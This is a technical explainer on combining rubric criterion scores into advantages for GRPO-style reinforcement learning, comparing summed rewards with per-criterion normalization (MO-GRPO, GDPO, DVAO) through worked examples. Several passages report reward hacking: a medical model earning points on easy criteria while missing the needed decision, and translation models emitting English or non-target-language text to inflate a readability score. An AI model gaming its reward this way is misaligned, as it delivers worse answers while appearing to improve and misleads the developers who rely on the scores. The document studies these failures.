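# Per-criterion advantages and summed rewards in rubric-based reinforcement learning

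## From a rubric's scores to a policy update

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as giving medical advice or explaining a result in chemistry. A rubric lists what a good response to a particular prompt should do or avoid, and each item is called a criterion. A second language model, the judge, scores each response on every criterion. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It uses one number per response, called the advantage, so the judge's scores have to be combined at some point before the update.

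### Rubrics and judges

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for a given prompt, each covering one dimension of quality such as correctness, clarity or safety. The criteria used in training tend to be narrower. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and about as many science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question.

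One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. The two "essential" criteria are applying the standard formula, which gives 780 milliequivalents, and recommending a safe first dose of about 150. The three "important" criteria are explaining why doctors begin with a partial correction, showing the calculation, and using the patient's weight and blood values. An "optional" criterion gives credit for interpreting one of those blood values, and a "pitfall" criterion concerns the risks of correcting too fast.

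The judge usually returns a pass or a fail for each criterion. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge answers a separate query for each criterion with a yes-or-no field and a short justification. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), the judge instead scores the whole rubric in one reply and can award part of a criterion's points. It also reads a source passage that the model in training never sees.

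### The standard weighted sum

Take one prompt and let the model write $G$ responses to it. These responses form a group. Write $r_{k,i}$ for the score of response $i$ on criterion $k$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), and $w_k$ for the weight that the rubric's author assigns to criterion $k$. The scores of response $i$ on all the criteria make up its reward vector. Gunjal and colleagues turn that vector into a number with a normalized weighted sum:

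$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\, r_{k,i}}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1 regardless of the rubric's length, which makes rewards comparable across prompts. In their experiments, each criterion's label determined its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall.

The weights on the bicarbonate question add up to 5.3. Suppose one response uses the patient's values and recommends 150 milliequivalents. A second uses the patient's values, applies the formula and recommends the result, 780 milliequivalents, which is five times the reference dose. If the judge fails both responses on everything else, each passes one essential and one important criterion and earns 1.7 out of 5.3, or 0.32.

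Pitfalls need some bookkeeping. Gunjal and colleagues phrase them positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so that a pass always adds to the score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps negative weights for undesirable properties and credits the absolute value of the weight when the property is absent, which amounts to the same thing. A third convention, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), subtracts points for each violation and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Within a group the subtraction differs from the other two conventions only by a constant and a scale factor, and the algorithm below cancels both. The clipping can matter, though, because two responses that both fall below zero come out equal however different their violations. It is simplest to assume the positive phrasing, with every $w_k$ at least zero, and to write the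 total as

$$R_i = \sum_k w_k\, r_{k,i}$$

without the denominator, which is the same for every response in a group.

*Rubrics as Rewards* also tests an alternative to the weighted sum, called implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the entire rubric and gives the response one overall rating from 1 to 10. This method produced the paper's best overall results, and the paper describes fixed weighted sums as more controllable but sometimes brittle. Implicit aggregation produces no separate criterion scores, so there is no choice about when to combine them. Most later work has still used the sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes aggregation as having "barely changed" while research effort went into writing better criteria, and *RubricArmor* (October 2026) uses the simplest version, the fraction of criteria that a response passes.

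### The policy gradient

In reinforcement learning the model in training is called the policy. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The basic update, the policy gradient, is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes response $i$ more probable. A positive advantage moves the parameters that way, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and an advantage of zero leaves the response out of the update.

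Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, trace the formula's derivation to the REINFORCE algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The aim is to raise the expected reward, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)$. Its gradient contains $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$, which equals $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. The gradient is therefore the average of $R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from the policy, and a handful of samples is enough to estimate it.

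This estimate is noisy when it uses raw rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response with a nonzero reward, and good responses gain only because they are pushed up more. Subtracting a baseline from the reward gives the advantage. Using the advantage instead of the raw reward reduces the noise without biasing the estimate, as long as the baseline does not depend on the response. Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is zero, and multiplying it by a constant baseline adds nothing to the estimate on average.

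For years the usual baseline came from a critic, a second trained network that predicts how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped the critic, which is typically about as large as the policy, and used the group instead. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, sets

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in response $i$ that same advantage. With totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Dividing all four totals by the sum of the weights would change nothing here, since the mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage is entirely a comparison with the other responses to the same prompt,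 which is why GRPO often runs with many samples per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64, and Gunjal and colleagues 16.

Clipping and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty also affect GRPO's update, but neither changes the advantage. Clipping cuts off a token's gradient once its probability has moved too far in the direction the advantage favours, relative to its value at sampling time. The KL penalty lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model. Many current recipes omit the penalty, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation gives its default coefficient as zero.

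Implementations also differ over the baseline and the denominator. Strictly, a group mean that includes response $i$ breaks the rule that the baseline must not depend on the response. Bhattarai and colleagues therefore average over the other $G-1$ responses, but the algebra shows that this only multiplies $R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)$ by $G/(G-1)$. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate also depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the squared deviations by $G-1$ instead of $G$ makes every advantage about 13% smaller in a group of four and 3% smaller in a group of 16. The convention with $G$ is the simpler one for small examples. Under it, the spread of criterion $k$ is

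$$\sigma_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(r_{k,i}-\mu_k\right)^2}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the criterion's mean score in the group. GRPO never computes $\sigma_k$. The only standard deviation in its formula is that of the totals.

### Four responses with the same total

This example uses a shortened version of the bicarbonate rubric, with three criteria of equal weight, $w_k = 1$. Criterion A is giving the safe dose, B is explaining partial correction, and C is addressing the patient's values. The model writes four responses. The first passes only A, the second only B, and the third and fourth only C.

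| Response | A: safe dose | B: explanation | C: patient's values | Total $R_i$ | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Down the columns, the scores are A = (1,0,0,0), B = (0,1,0,0) and C = (0,0,1,1). Every total is 1, so the mean is 1, and every numerator in GRPO's formula is zero, as is the standard deviation. Implementations avoid dividing zero by zero either by adding a small constant to the denominator or, as Bhattarai and colleagues do, by setting the advantage to zero. Leaving out the division, an option in Hugging Face's implementation, also gives zero. The reward part of the update is therefore zero, even though the model wrote three different kinds of response and the judge scored them differently.

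Some training recipes discard such groups. Wang and colleagues describe dynamic sampling, which drops any prompt whose responses all received the same reward. Hugging Face's software logs the share of samples whose group has a reward standard deviation of zero, which its documentation describes as "little diversity for that prompt (all answers are correct or incorrect)". That description is right for a single pass/fail reward but not necessarily for a rubric, as the table shows.

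Zero may be the right answer. Equal weights can be read as the rubric author's statement that passing A is worth exactly as much as passing C. On that reading, the four responses are equally good, and an algorithm that favored one of them would be adding a preference that the rubric does not contain. Bhattarai and colleagues accept something close to this. They note that different reward vectors can have the same weighted total and that the optimizer receives no separate gradient for each criterion. In their view, a rubric helps by improving the measurement, because a missed criterion still lowers the total by exactly its weighted share.

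But rubric weights probably don't mean that much. The values 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 were picked by hand for four labels. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels in an ablation, the trained model scored 38.8% on a held-out set of health questions, compared with 37.2% with the labels. That gap is too small to show that labels do harm, but it gives no sign that the finer distinctions of importance helped much.

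*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives stronger evidence against treating criteria as interchangeable. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics with the weighted sum as the reward. The model's score on the benchmark's question-specific rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to earn points on easy criteria while missing a decision the answer needed. Grouping the same criteria so that all those in a group had to be met together recovered about a third of the loss. With this change, GRPO still receives a single number, computed by a different rule.

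Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, also keep a single number but compute it so that ties are rarer. They use a model from educational testing that accounts for how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from poor ones. The reward is the level of quality that best fits both a prior and the response's full pattern of passes and fails. In one comparison, taking difficulty into account separated 83.3% of the response pairs with equal pass counts on medical prompts and 39.3% on science prompts, so responses scored with real rubrics often pass different criteria despite having equal counts. Breaking ties did not improve every model. With one training run per condition, the average share of criteria passed was 1.7 points above ordinary GRPO for one model, 0.1 above it for a second and 0.2 below it for a third.

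Both of these remedies change how the vector becomes a number. A method can also change when this happens. GRPO with a summed reward adds the scores before any comparison within the group. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results, and older multi-objective methods keep separate critics or gradients and combine them later still. Postponing the addition has no effect unless the method first applies something nonlinear, such as division by $\sigma_k$, to the separate criteria. The policy gradient is linear in the advantage, so if each criterion had its own baseline and its own gradient, the weighted sum of those gradients would equal the gradient for $R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)$, ignoring clipping. For the four responses above, that gradient would again be zero.

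## How summing weights each criterion by its spread

GRPO never computes the spread of an individual criterion, but a few lines of algebra show how that spread still affects every advantage.

### The effective weight

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Centering the totals therefore gives the same result as centering each criterion and then adding:

$$R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R) = \sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i}-\mu_k)$$

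Write $z_{k,i} = (r_{k,i}-\mu_k)/\sigma_k$ for the standardized score, the number of standard deviations by which response $i$ beats the group's average on criterion $k$. Each bracket above equals $\sigma_k z_{k,i}$. If $\sigma_R$ is the spread of the totals, GRPO's advantage is

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\; z_{k,i}$$

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) prove the same identity in *DVAO*. The fraction in front of $z_{k,i}$ is the effective weight of criterion $k$. All criteria in a group share the same $\sigma_R$ (which also depends on how the criteria correlate), so their relative influence depends only on $w_k\sigma_k$, the stated weight times the spread. A criterion that every response passes, or that every response fails, has no spread and no influence, because it adds the same amount to every total and centering removes that amount.

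For a pass/fail criterion with pass rate $p$ in the group, the spread is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, a formula that *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) uses to analyze GRPO with a single binary reward. Suppose that in a group of eight responses to the bicarbonate prompt, one gives the safe dose (A) and four others use the patient's values (C). Both criteria have a stated weight of 1, but the spread is 0.33 for A and 0.50 for C.

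| Responses | A | C | Total | Contribution of A | Contribution of C | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.81 | −1.03 | +0.77 |
| 2 to 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.26 | +1.03 | +0.77 |
| 6 to 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.26 | −1.03 | −1.29 |

(Entries are rounded.) The totals have a spread of 0.48, so the effective weights are 0.68 for A and 1.03 for C. C has about 1.5 times as much influence as A, though the rubric's author weighted them equally.

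Response 1 still gets the same advantage as responses 2 to 5. In either column, a pass and a fail differ by 2.07, which is $w_k/\sigma_R$. Summing keeps the stated weights exactly if they are measured per pass, and multiplies them by each criterion's spread if they are measured per standard deviation. Much of the disagreement about summed rewards is about which unit a rubric's author has in mind.

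A criterion with a lower stated weight can have more influence than one with a higher weight if its scores are more spread out. With the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*, if one response in eight passes an essential criterion (1.0) and half pass an important one (0.7), multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the criterion's scores gives 0.33 and 0.35, so the important criterion has slightly more influence. These figures also change during training. As a criterion's pass rate rises from one in eight to one half, its standard deviation grows by half, then shrinks to zero by the time every response passes.

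Pass/fail scores limit how much the nonzero spreads in a group can differ, while rewards on arbitrary scales have no such limit. The smallest nonzero spread is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, where $G$ is the group size, and it occurs when a criterion has a single pass or a single fail. The maximum spread, 0.50, is 1.5 times as large in a group of eight, 2.1 times in a group of 16 and 4.0 times in a group of 64.

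Dividing by $\sigma_R$ can cancel a criterion's stated weight. If only one criterion varies in a group, then $\sigma_R = w_k\sigma_k$ and its effective weight is exactly 1, however small the stated weight. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) gives an example. Its main reward is +1 for a response that agrees with the group's majority answer and −1 for one that does not. An auxiliary reward with a coefficient of 0.1 can add or subtract at most 0.05, far too little to lift a dissenting response above an agreeing one. But when all the responses agree, even on a wrong answer, the main reward is constant, the coefficient cancels, and the auxiliary reward alone produces full-size advantages.

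### MO-GRPO's theorem

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, describe the weighting by spread as a weakness of GRPO. Their Theorem 1 gives the correlation between one reward and the advantage. For an unweighted sum of rewards $r_1, r_2, \dots$ it is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + X_k}{\sigma_k\,\sigma_R}, \qquad X_k = \sum_{j\neq k}\operatorname{Cov}(r_k, r_j)$$

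The numerator is the covariance of $r_k$ with the total, which includes $r_k$. The theorem assumes an infinitely large group, but the formula also holds for a finite group if the variances and covariances are computed from that group. When the rewards are uncorrelated, $X_k$ is zero and the correlation is $\sigma_k/\sigma_R$, which is the effective weight.

In the paper's simulation, two independent rewards have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}$, or 5.10, so the rewards correlate with the advantage at 0.20 and 0.98. Squaring these correlations shows that the first reward accounts for about 4% of the variance in the advantages and the second for about 96%.

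Leaving out the division by $\sigma_R$ does not change this weighting. The division rescales all the advantages in a group by the same factor, so it cannot alter the balance between rewards. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that only subtracts the group mean, has the same correlations, by another theorem in the paper.

Multiplying the reward with the smaller spread by 5 would bring both correlations to 0.71. This works when the spreads are known and constant, which they may not be in practice. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), which trains image generators on a faithfulness score and an aesthetic score, describes the weights of such a sum as extremely hard to tune. To address this, Ichihara and colleagues' MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own spread in the group before adding.

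### A bandit with one very noisy reward

The simplest test of MO-GRPO is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among 50 actions, called arms. Each arm has a true value, drawn at random with a standard deviation of 1, and each choice returns three rewards. The first is the true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The second is the true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, minus a tenth of the first reward, so the two conflict. The third is the true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agents sampled eight actions at a time for 5,000 steps, with five random seeds. MO-GRPO found a better policy sooner than GRPO or Dr. GRPO, both of which learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all.

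The design makes this outcome hard to avoid. The rewards all rise with the same true value, so the arm that is best on one is best on all three. The reward with the largest spread is almost pure noise. If the agent picks all arms equally often, as it roughly would at the start, a short calculation from the design gives a correlation of about 0.31 between the summed reward's advantage and the true value. Dividing each reward by its spread before summing raises the correlation to about 0.91.

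It is easy to build a bandit that favors the sum. Suppose one reward is ten times the true value, without noise, and the other is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The summed reward then correlates almost perfectly with the true value. Equalizing the two spreads cuts the correlation to 0.71, because noise now makes up half of the variance in the advantage. The bandit experiment confirms that GRPO gives the most weight to the reward with the largest spread. Whether that is a fault depends on how much of that spread is noise, which the experimenters chose.

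### Translation into readable Japanese

The translation experiments are more realistic. Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using two rewards. BLEURT is a learned score of translation accuracy, and jReadability measures how easy a Japanese text is to read. jReadability had the larger standard deviation throughout GRPO training, and it was 2.2 to 3.4 times BLEURT's across the domains of the 2024 test set. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model, considering both accuracy and readability. The last column gives the win rate.

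| Model | Training | BLEURT | jReadability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | none | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.73 | 68.4% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | none | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.66 | 69.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | none | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
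| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. In one extreme example, Llama answered a request for Japanese with a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 on readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. The readability score was high because the formula penalizes difficult Japanese words, and an English sentence has none.

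So the reward with the larger spread dominated, as the theorem predicts. The win rates are harder to interpret. Sarashina lost accuracy under GRPO but still beat its untrained version 66% of the time, so the trade was not obviously bad. Qwen's rewards under MO-GRPO were within 0.01 of their starting values, but its win rate was 88.8%, the highest in the table. The judge must have been responding to something that neither reward measures.

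Models trained with Dr. GRPO ended up much closer to the untrained models than those trained with GRPO, even though the two methods have the same correlations. This is probably because Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the spread. With score spreads of 0.2 or less, that makes its advantages at least several times smaller, while the KL penalty stays the same. If so, part of the damage under GRPO came from how far the models moved, not only from the balance between the rewards.

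The trade-off under GRPO grew with the size of the group. As the group grew from two to six samples per prompt, Sarashina's readability rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its BLEURT score fell from 0.67 to 0.64, while MO-GRPO's scores barely changed. The trade-off did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, which gained readability under GRPO and kept its BLEURT score at 0.68. It was mild in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose BLEURT score fell from 0.59 to 0.57.

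In a follow-up test on translation into Chinese, the small Llama again learned to avoid the target language under GRPO and Dr. GRPO. The share of its outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% under GRPO and 70.7% under Dr. GRPO, but fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO. The win rates were 33.2%, 28.3% and 71.7%, respectively. Ichihara and colleagues then added a huge penalty to the readability reward for any output in the wrong language. The share dropped to 1.2% or less for all three methods, and the win rates became 71.5%, 69.6% and 74.0%. In groups that mixed Chinese with other languages, the penalty must have increased the spread of the readability reward, and therefore its effective weight under GRPO. GRPO still improved because the extra spread now reflected whether an output was in Chinese.

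The other test replaced the group's mean and standard deviation with fixed values for each reward, estimated once on older data. This removed the reward hacking almost as well as MO-GRPO did. The paper concludes that a reasonable scale for the rewards matters more than normalization within each group, though it adds that fixed statistics could fail when the domains in the data differ. A fixed scale is a different choice of $w_k$, so this result suggests that a sum with better weights would have avoided most of the reward hacking.

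The last experiment trained models to follow general instructions, using a reward model that tends to prefer long answers and a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's score on the reward model from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. Dr. GRPO moved both scores further, to 6.24 and 0.34. MO-GRPO left them almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The results for Llama had the same pattern. Ichihara and colleagues consider staying near the untrained model the best behavior when two important rewards conflict. They may be right, but it also means that the training achieved almost nothing.

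### The case for keeping the spread

The best argument for the sum is that it optimizes the objective the rubric's author wrote down. If the author wants to maximize the expected weighted total, the update should follow the gradient of that total. The gradient for a single criterion is the covariance between its score and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its length is at most $\sigma_k$ times a number that depends only on the policy. A criterion with little spread therefore has a small gradient. GRPO gives it a small effective weight because a small change in the policy can change its expected score only slightly. Dividing by $\sigma_R$ changes the length of the step for that prompt but not its direction.

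*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a related result for a single reward. If a reward model's scores vary little across the initial policy's responses, the objective is flat and the true reward rises slowly, however accurate the model is. The paper also points out that variance does not depend on accuracy, so a large spread can move the policy quickly in a poor direction.

Sometimes the spread is also a deliberate choice. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) trains a model to write fast programs for graphics processors. A program earns 0.4 if it compiles, another 1.0 if its output is correct, and up to 1.5 more for speed. Correctness is therefore worth two and a half times as much as compiling, and equalizing the spreads in each group would remove that ratio. Normalizing the total reward did make training collapse, because dividing by a tiny $\sigma_R$ magnified small differences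 when most programs in a group earned nearly the same total. Subtracting the mean without dividing fixed this and kept the criteria's relative values.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gives similar advice for language-model agents that receive an extra reward tied to their own predictions. Combining the two rewards is harmful when the main reward varies little within a group compared with the extra one. If the extra reward must stay, the paper recommends subtracting only the mean. Decoupled normalization did worse, based on two training runs with decoupled normalization.

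Jiang and colleagues build their method, DVAO, on the idea that a high spread marks a strong learning signal. It standardizes each reward and then weights it by

$$\frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l}$$

DVAO's weights are the effective weights of the ordinary sum, rescaled to add up to 1. Within a group, its advantages are GRPO's multiplied by a common factor, $\sigma_R/\sum_l w_l\sigma_l$, which is never more than 1. In a test on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 42.2% accuracy with DVAO, 39.0% with the plain sum, and 38.8% when the two rewards were standardized and added with equal weights. A method can therefore keep the spread in its weights and do well, but the result doesn't show that the spread caused the gain. The plain sum balances the two rewards in the same way, so DVAO's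 improvement over it has to come from the common factor, which shrinks the updates from some groups more than others.

A practitioner's report, Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), also supports summing. Verma trained a search agent on five rewards, including answer accuracy, grounding in sources and cost. Four attempts at normalizing the rewards separately all did worse than a summed reward, which Verma attributes to dilution of the accuracy signal. This evidence is weak because one of the four runs crashed, another ran out of memory, and the summed reward already had a gate that made credit for good behavior depend on a correct answer.

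Examiners have had a similar argument about how to measure the weight of an exam's components. A common measure, like the effective weight, uses the variance of the marks. *A more generally useful measure of the weight of examination components*, from the exam board AQA, questions whether such measures suit exams that are not norm-referenced (those that do not grade candidates against one another) and proposes a measure based on the value of a mark instead. Rubric training resembles both kinds of exam, because GRPO grades responses against one another while the rubric describes what a good answer contains regardless of the other responses. An author who thinks in terms of what a good answer contains will care about the value of a pass, which the sum preserves.

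This defense works best when the scores share a meaningful unit, as passes on a rubric arguably do. It is much weaker for BLEURT and jReadability, whose scales weren't designed to be added together. Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) seem to make a similar distinction in *DECOMPOSER*. They warn that high-variance components can dominate a sum, and they normalize a rubric score separately from a measure of musical accuracy, but they compute the rubric score as a plain average of 12 yes-or-no checks.

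Two problems remain even for pass/fail criteria. The first is that spread can be noise, so a method that relies on it also relies on noise, a limitation that Jiang and colleagues acknowledge for DVAO. The second is that $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is symmetric, so a criterion that 15 of 16 responses pass has the same spread as one that only 1 of 16 passes. If their stated weights are equal, the sum gives both criteria the same influence, even though there is little left to gain on the first and almost everything to gain on the second.

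## Normalizing each criterion before adding

Decoupled normalization divides each criterion's scores by their standard deviation $\sigma_k$ before adding them, which removes $\sigma_k$ from the effective weight. A criterion passed by one response in 16 then enters the total with the same variance as a criterion passed by half of them.

### The GDPO procedure

The version that training libraries have adopted is GDPO, or Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, which a team at NVIDIA published in January 2026. In the notation used so far, *GDPO* computes advantages in five steps:

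1. Sample $G$ responses to each prompt in the batch, and score every response on every criterion.
2. Within each group, subtract the criterion's mean from each score and divide by the criterion's spread. This gives the standardized score $z_{k,i}$.
3. Multiply each standardized score by the criterion's stated weight $w_k$.
4. Add the results to get one number per response, $D_i = \sum_k w_k z_{k,i}$.
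5. Take these numbers from all the groups in the batch, subtract their mean and divide by their standard deviation.

In symbols, the last step is

$$A_i = \frac{D_i - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(D)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(D) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The rest of GRPO stays as it was, including the clipping and the use of one advantage for every token in a response.

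The weights have to come after the division in step 2. Multiplying a criterion's scores by $w_k$ beforehand would also multiply their spread by $w_k$, so the division would cancel the weight.

If every response in a group passes a criterion, or every response fails it, step 2 becomes zero divided by zero. The code on *GDPO*'s project page avoids this by adding 0.0001 to each spread. The numerator is still zero, so the criterion contributes nothing to any response in that group, just as under a summed reward.

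The added constant hardly affects a pass/fail criterion that varies within the group. In a group of 16, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.24, which occurs when one response differs from the rest, and adding 0.0001 lowers the criterion's contribution by about 0.04%. Only continuous scores with a standard deviation near 0.0001 shrink noticeably. A reward with a standard deviation of 0.001, which could easily be noise, still keeps 91% of its standardized size.

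### The batch-wide step

The sums in step 4 get larger as a rubric gets longer. Each standardized score has a variance of 1 in any group where its criterion varies. With $K$ uncorrelated criteria, all of weight 1, the sums therefore have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{K}$, or about 2.6 for seven criteria. If the criteria always pass and fail together, the standard deviation is $K$, or 7 for seven criteria. The reward part of the gradient is proportional to the advantage, so longer rubrics would produce larger updates. Step 5 prevents this by giving the advantages a standard deviation of 1 across the batch, however many criteria there are.

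Subtracting the batch mean normally changes nothing, because the sums in each group already average zero. The division rescales the advantages, but it uses one divisor for the whole batch, so it preserves differences in scale between groups that GRPO's division would remove. For example, a group whose three criteria always pass and fail together keeps advantages three times as large as those of a group in which only one criterion varies.

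The divisor also shrinks during training as the policy learns to pass some criteria every time, because the standardized scores for those criteria are then zero. If scores still vary in only one group in four, and only on a single criterion of weight 1 in each, the standard deviation across the batch is 0.5, and step 5 doubles the advantages in those groups. This keeps the updates from shrinking as criteria saturate, but it also concentrates them on fewer prompts.

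Appendix A of *GDPO* compares training with and without the batch step and reports that runs without it occasionally failed to converge. The evidence is thin, since it consists of a single plot and the paper doesn't explain the failures. The number of rewards probably wasn't the main cause, because the experiments use only two or three, which would enlarge the sums by a factor of just 1.4 or 1.7 if the rewards were uncorrelated. The changing divisor is another possible cause, but the paper doesn't test it.

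### The four responses again

In the four-response example from the bicarbonate rubric, every response passed exactly one criterion, and GRPO gave them all an advantage of zero. Criteria A and B each have one pass in four, so each has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. On either criterion, a pass gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.732$ and a fail gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.577$. Criterion C has two passes, so its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and a pass gets 1 and a fail gets −1.

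| Response | $z$ for A | $z$ for B | $z$ for C | Sum $D_i$ | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.732 | −0.577 | −1 | +0.155 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.577 | +1.732 | −1 | +0.155 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.577 | −0.577 | +1 | −0.155 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.577 | −0.577 | +1 | −0.155 | 0 |

The final advantages depend on the other groups in the batch. If the batch contained only this group, the divisor would be 0.155 and the advantages would be +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the sums across the batch had a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}$, as they would with three uncorrelated criteria that always vary, the advantages would be about ±0.09.

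These figures use the standard deviation that divides by $G$. The project page's code divides by $G-1$, which reduces the magnitude of these sums to 0.134. Every other sum in the batch shrinks by the same factor, so step 5 removes the difference, apart from the tiny effect of the added constants.

### MO-GRPO and equal correlations

The idea of standardizing each reward before adding predates *GDPO*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues published in September 2025, uses the sum in step 4 with every weight equal to 1 and no batch step. *Multi-GRPO* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) applied the same idea to image generation. *GDPO* cites neither paper.

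MO-GRPO's Theorem 2 gives the correlation between one reward and the resulting advantage. Write $\rho_{kj}$ for the correlation between rewards $k$ and $j$. For $K$ rewards, the theorem is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{1 + Z_k}{\sqrt{K + Y}}, \qquad Z_k = \sum_{j \neq k} \rho_{kj}, \qquad Y = \sum_k Z_k$$

The numerator is the covariance of one standardized reward with the sum of all the standardized rewards, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that sum. If the rewards are uncorrelated, $Z_k$ and $Y$ are zero and every reward has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage. In the simulation with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the summed reward gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, whereas MO-GRPO gives 0.71 for both. With seven uncorrelated criteria, each correlation is 0.38.

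Like Theorem 1, the formula holds within a finite group, where criteria can be strongly correlated if the group is small. In the four-response example, passing one criterion means failing the other two. If the three criteria were uncorrelated, each would have a correlation of 0.58 with the advantage. The full formula gives 0.58 for A, 0.58 for B and −1 for C. The correlation for C is negative because responses 3 and 4, the only ones that pass it, have the lower sums.

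### Rescaling a reward and ranking responses

Ichihara and colleagues also prove that a positive affine rescaling of a reward, from $r_k$ to $a\,r_k + b$ with $a > 0$, does not change how MO-GRPO ranks responses. The mean becomes $a\mu_k + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma_k$, so $a$ and $b$ cancel in the standardized score. If we ignore the small constant, the advantages themselves also stay the same.

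Normalizing each criterion separately is convenient when rewards come from learned models with arbitrary scales. Multiplying a readability score by 100 makes no difference. The scale can also vary between prompts, because each group has its own mean and spread. For a pass/fail criterion, only the pattern of passes in the group matters, so a judge could award 1 point or 10 for a pass with the same result.

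GRPO does not have this property. If one response passes only A and another passes only B, they tie under an unweighted sum, but doubling the points for A puts the first response ahead. A rubric author may have doubled the points to produce this ranking. MO-GRPO would discard that choice, while GDPO can keep it if the author enters it as a weight in step 3.

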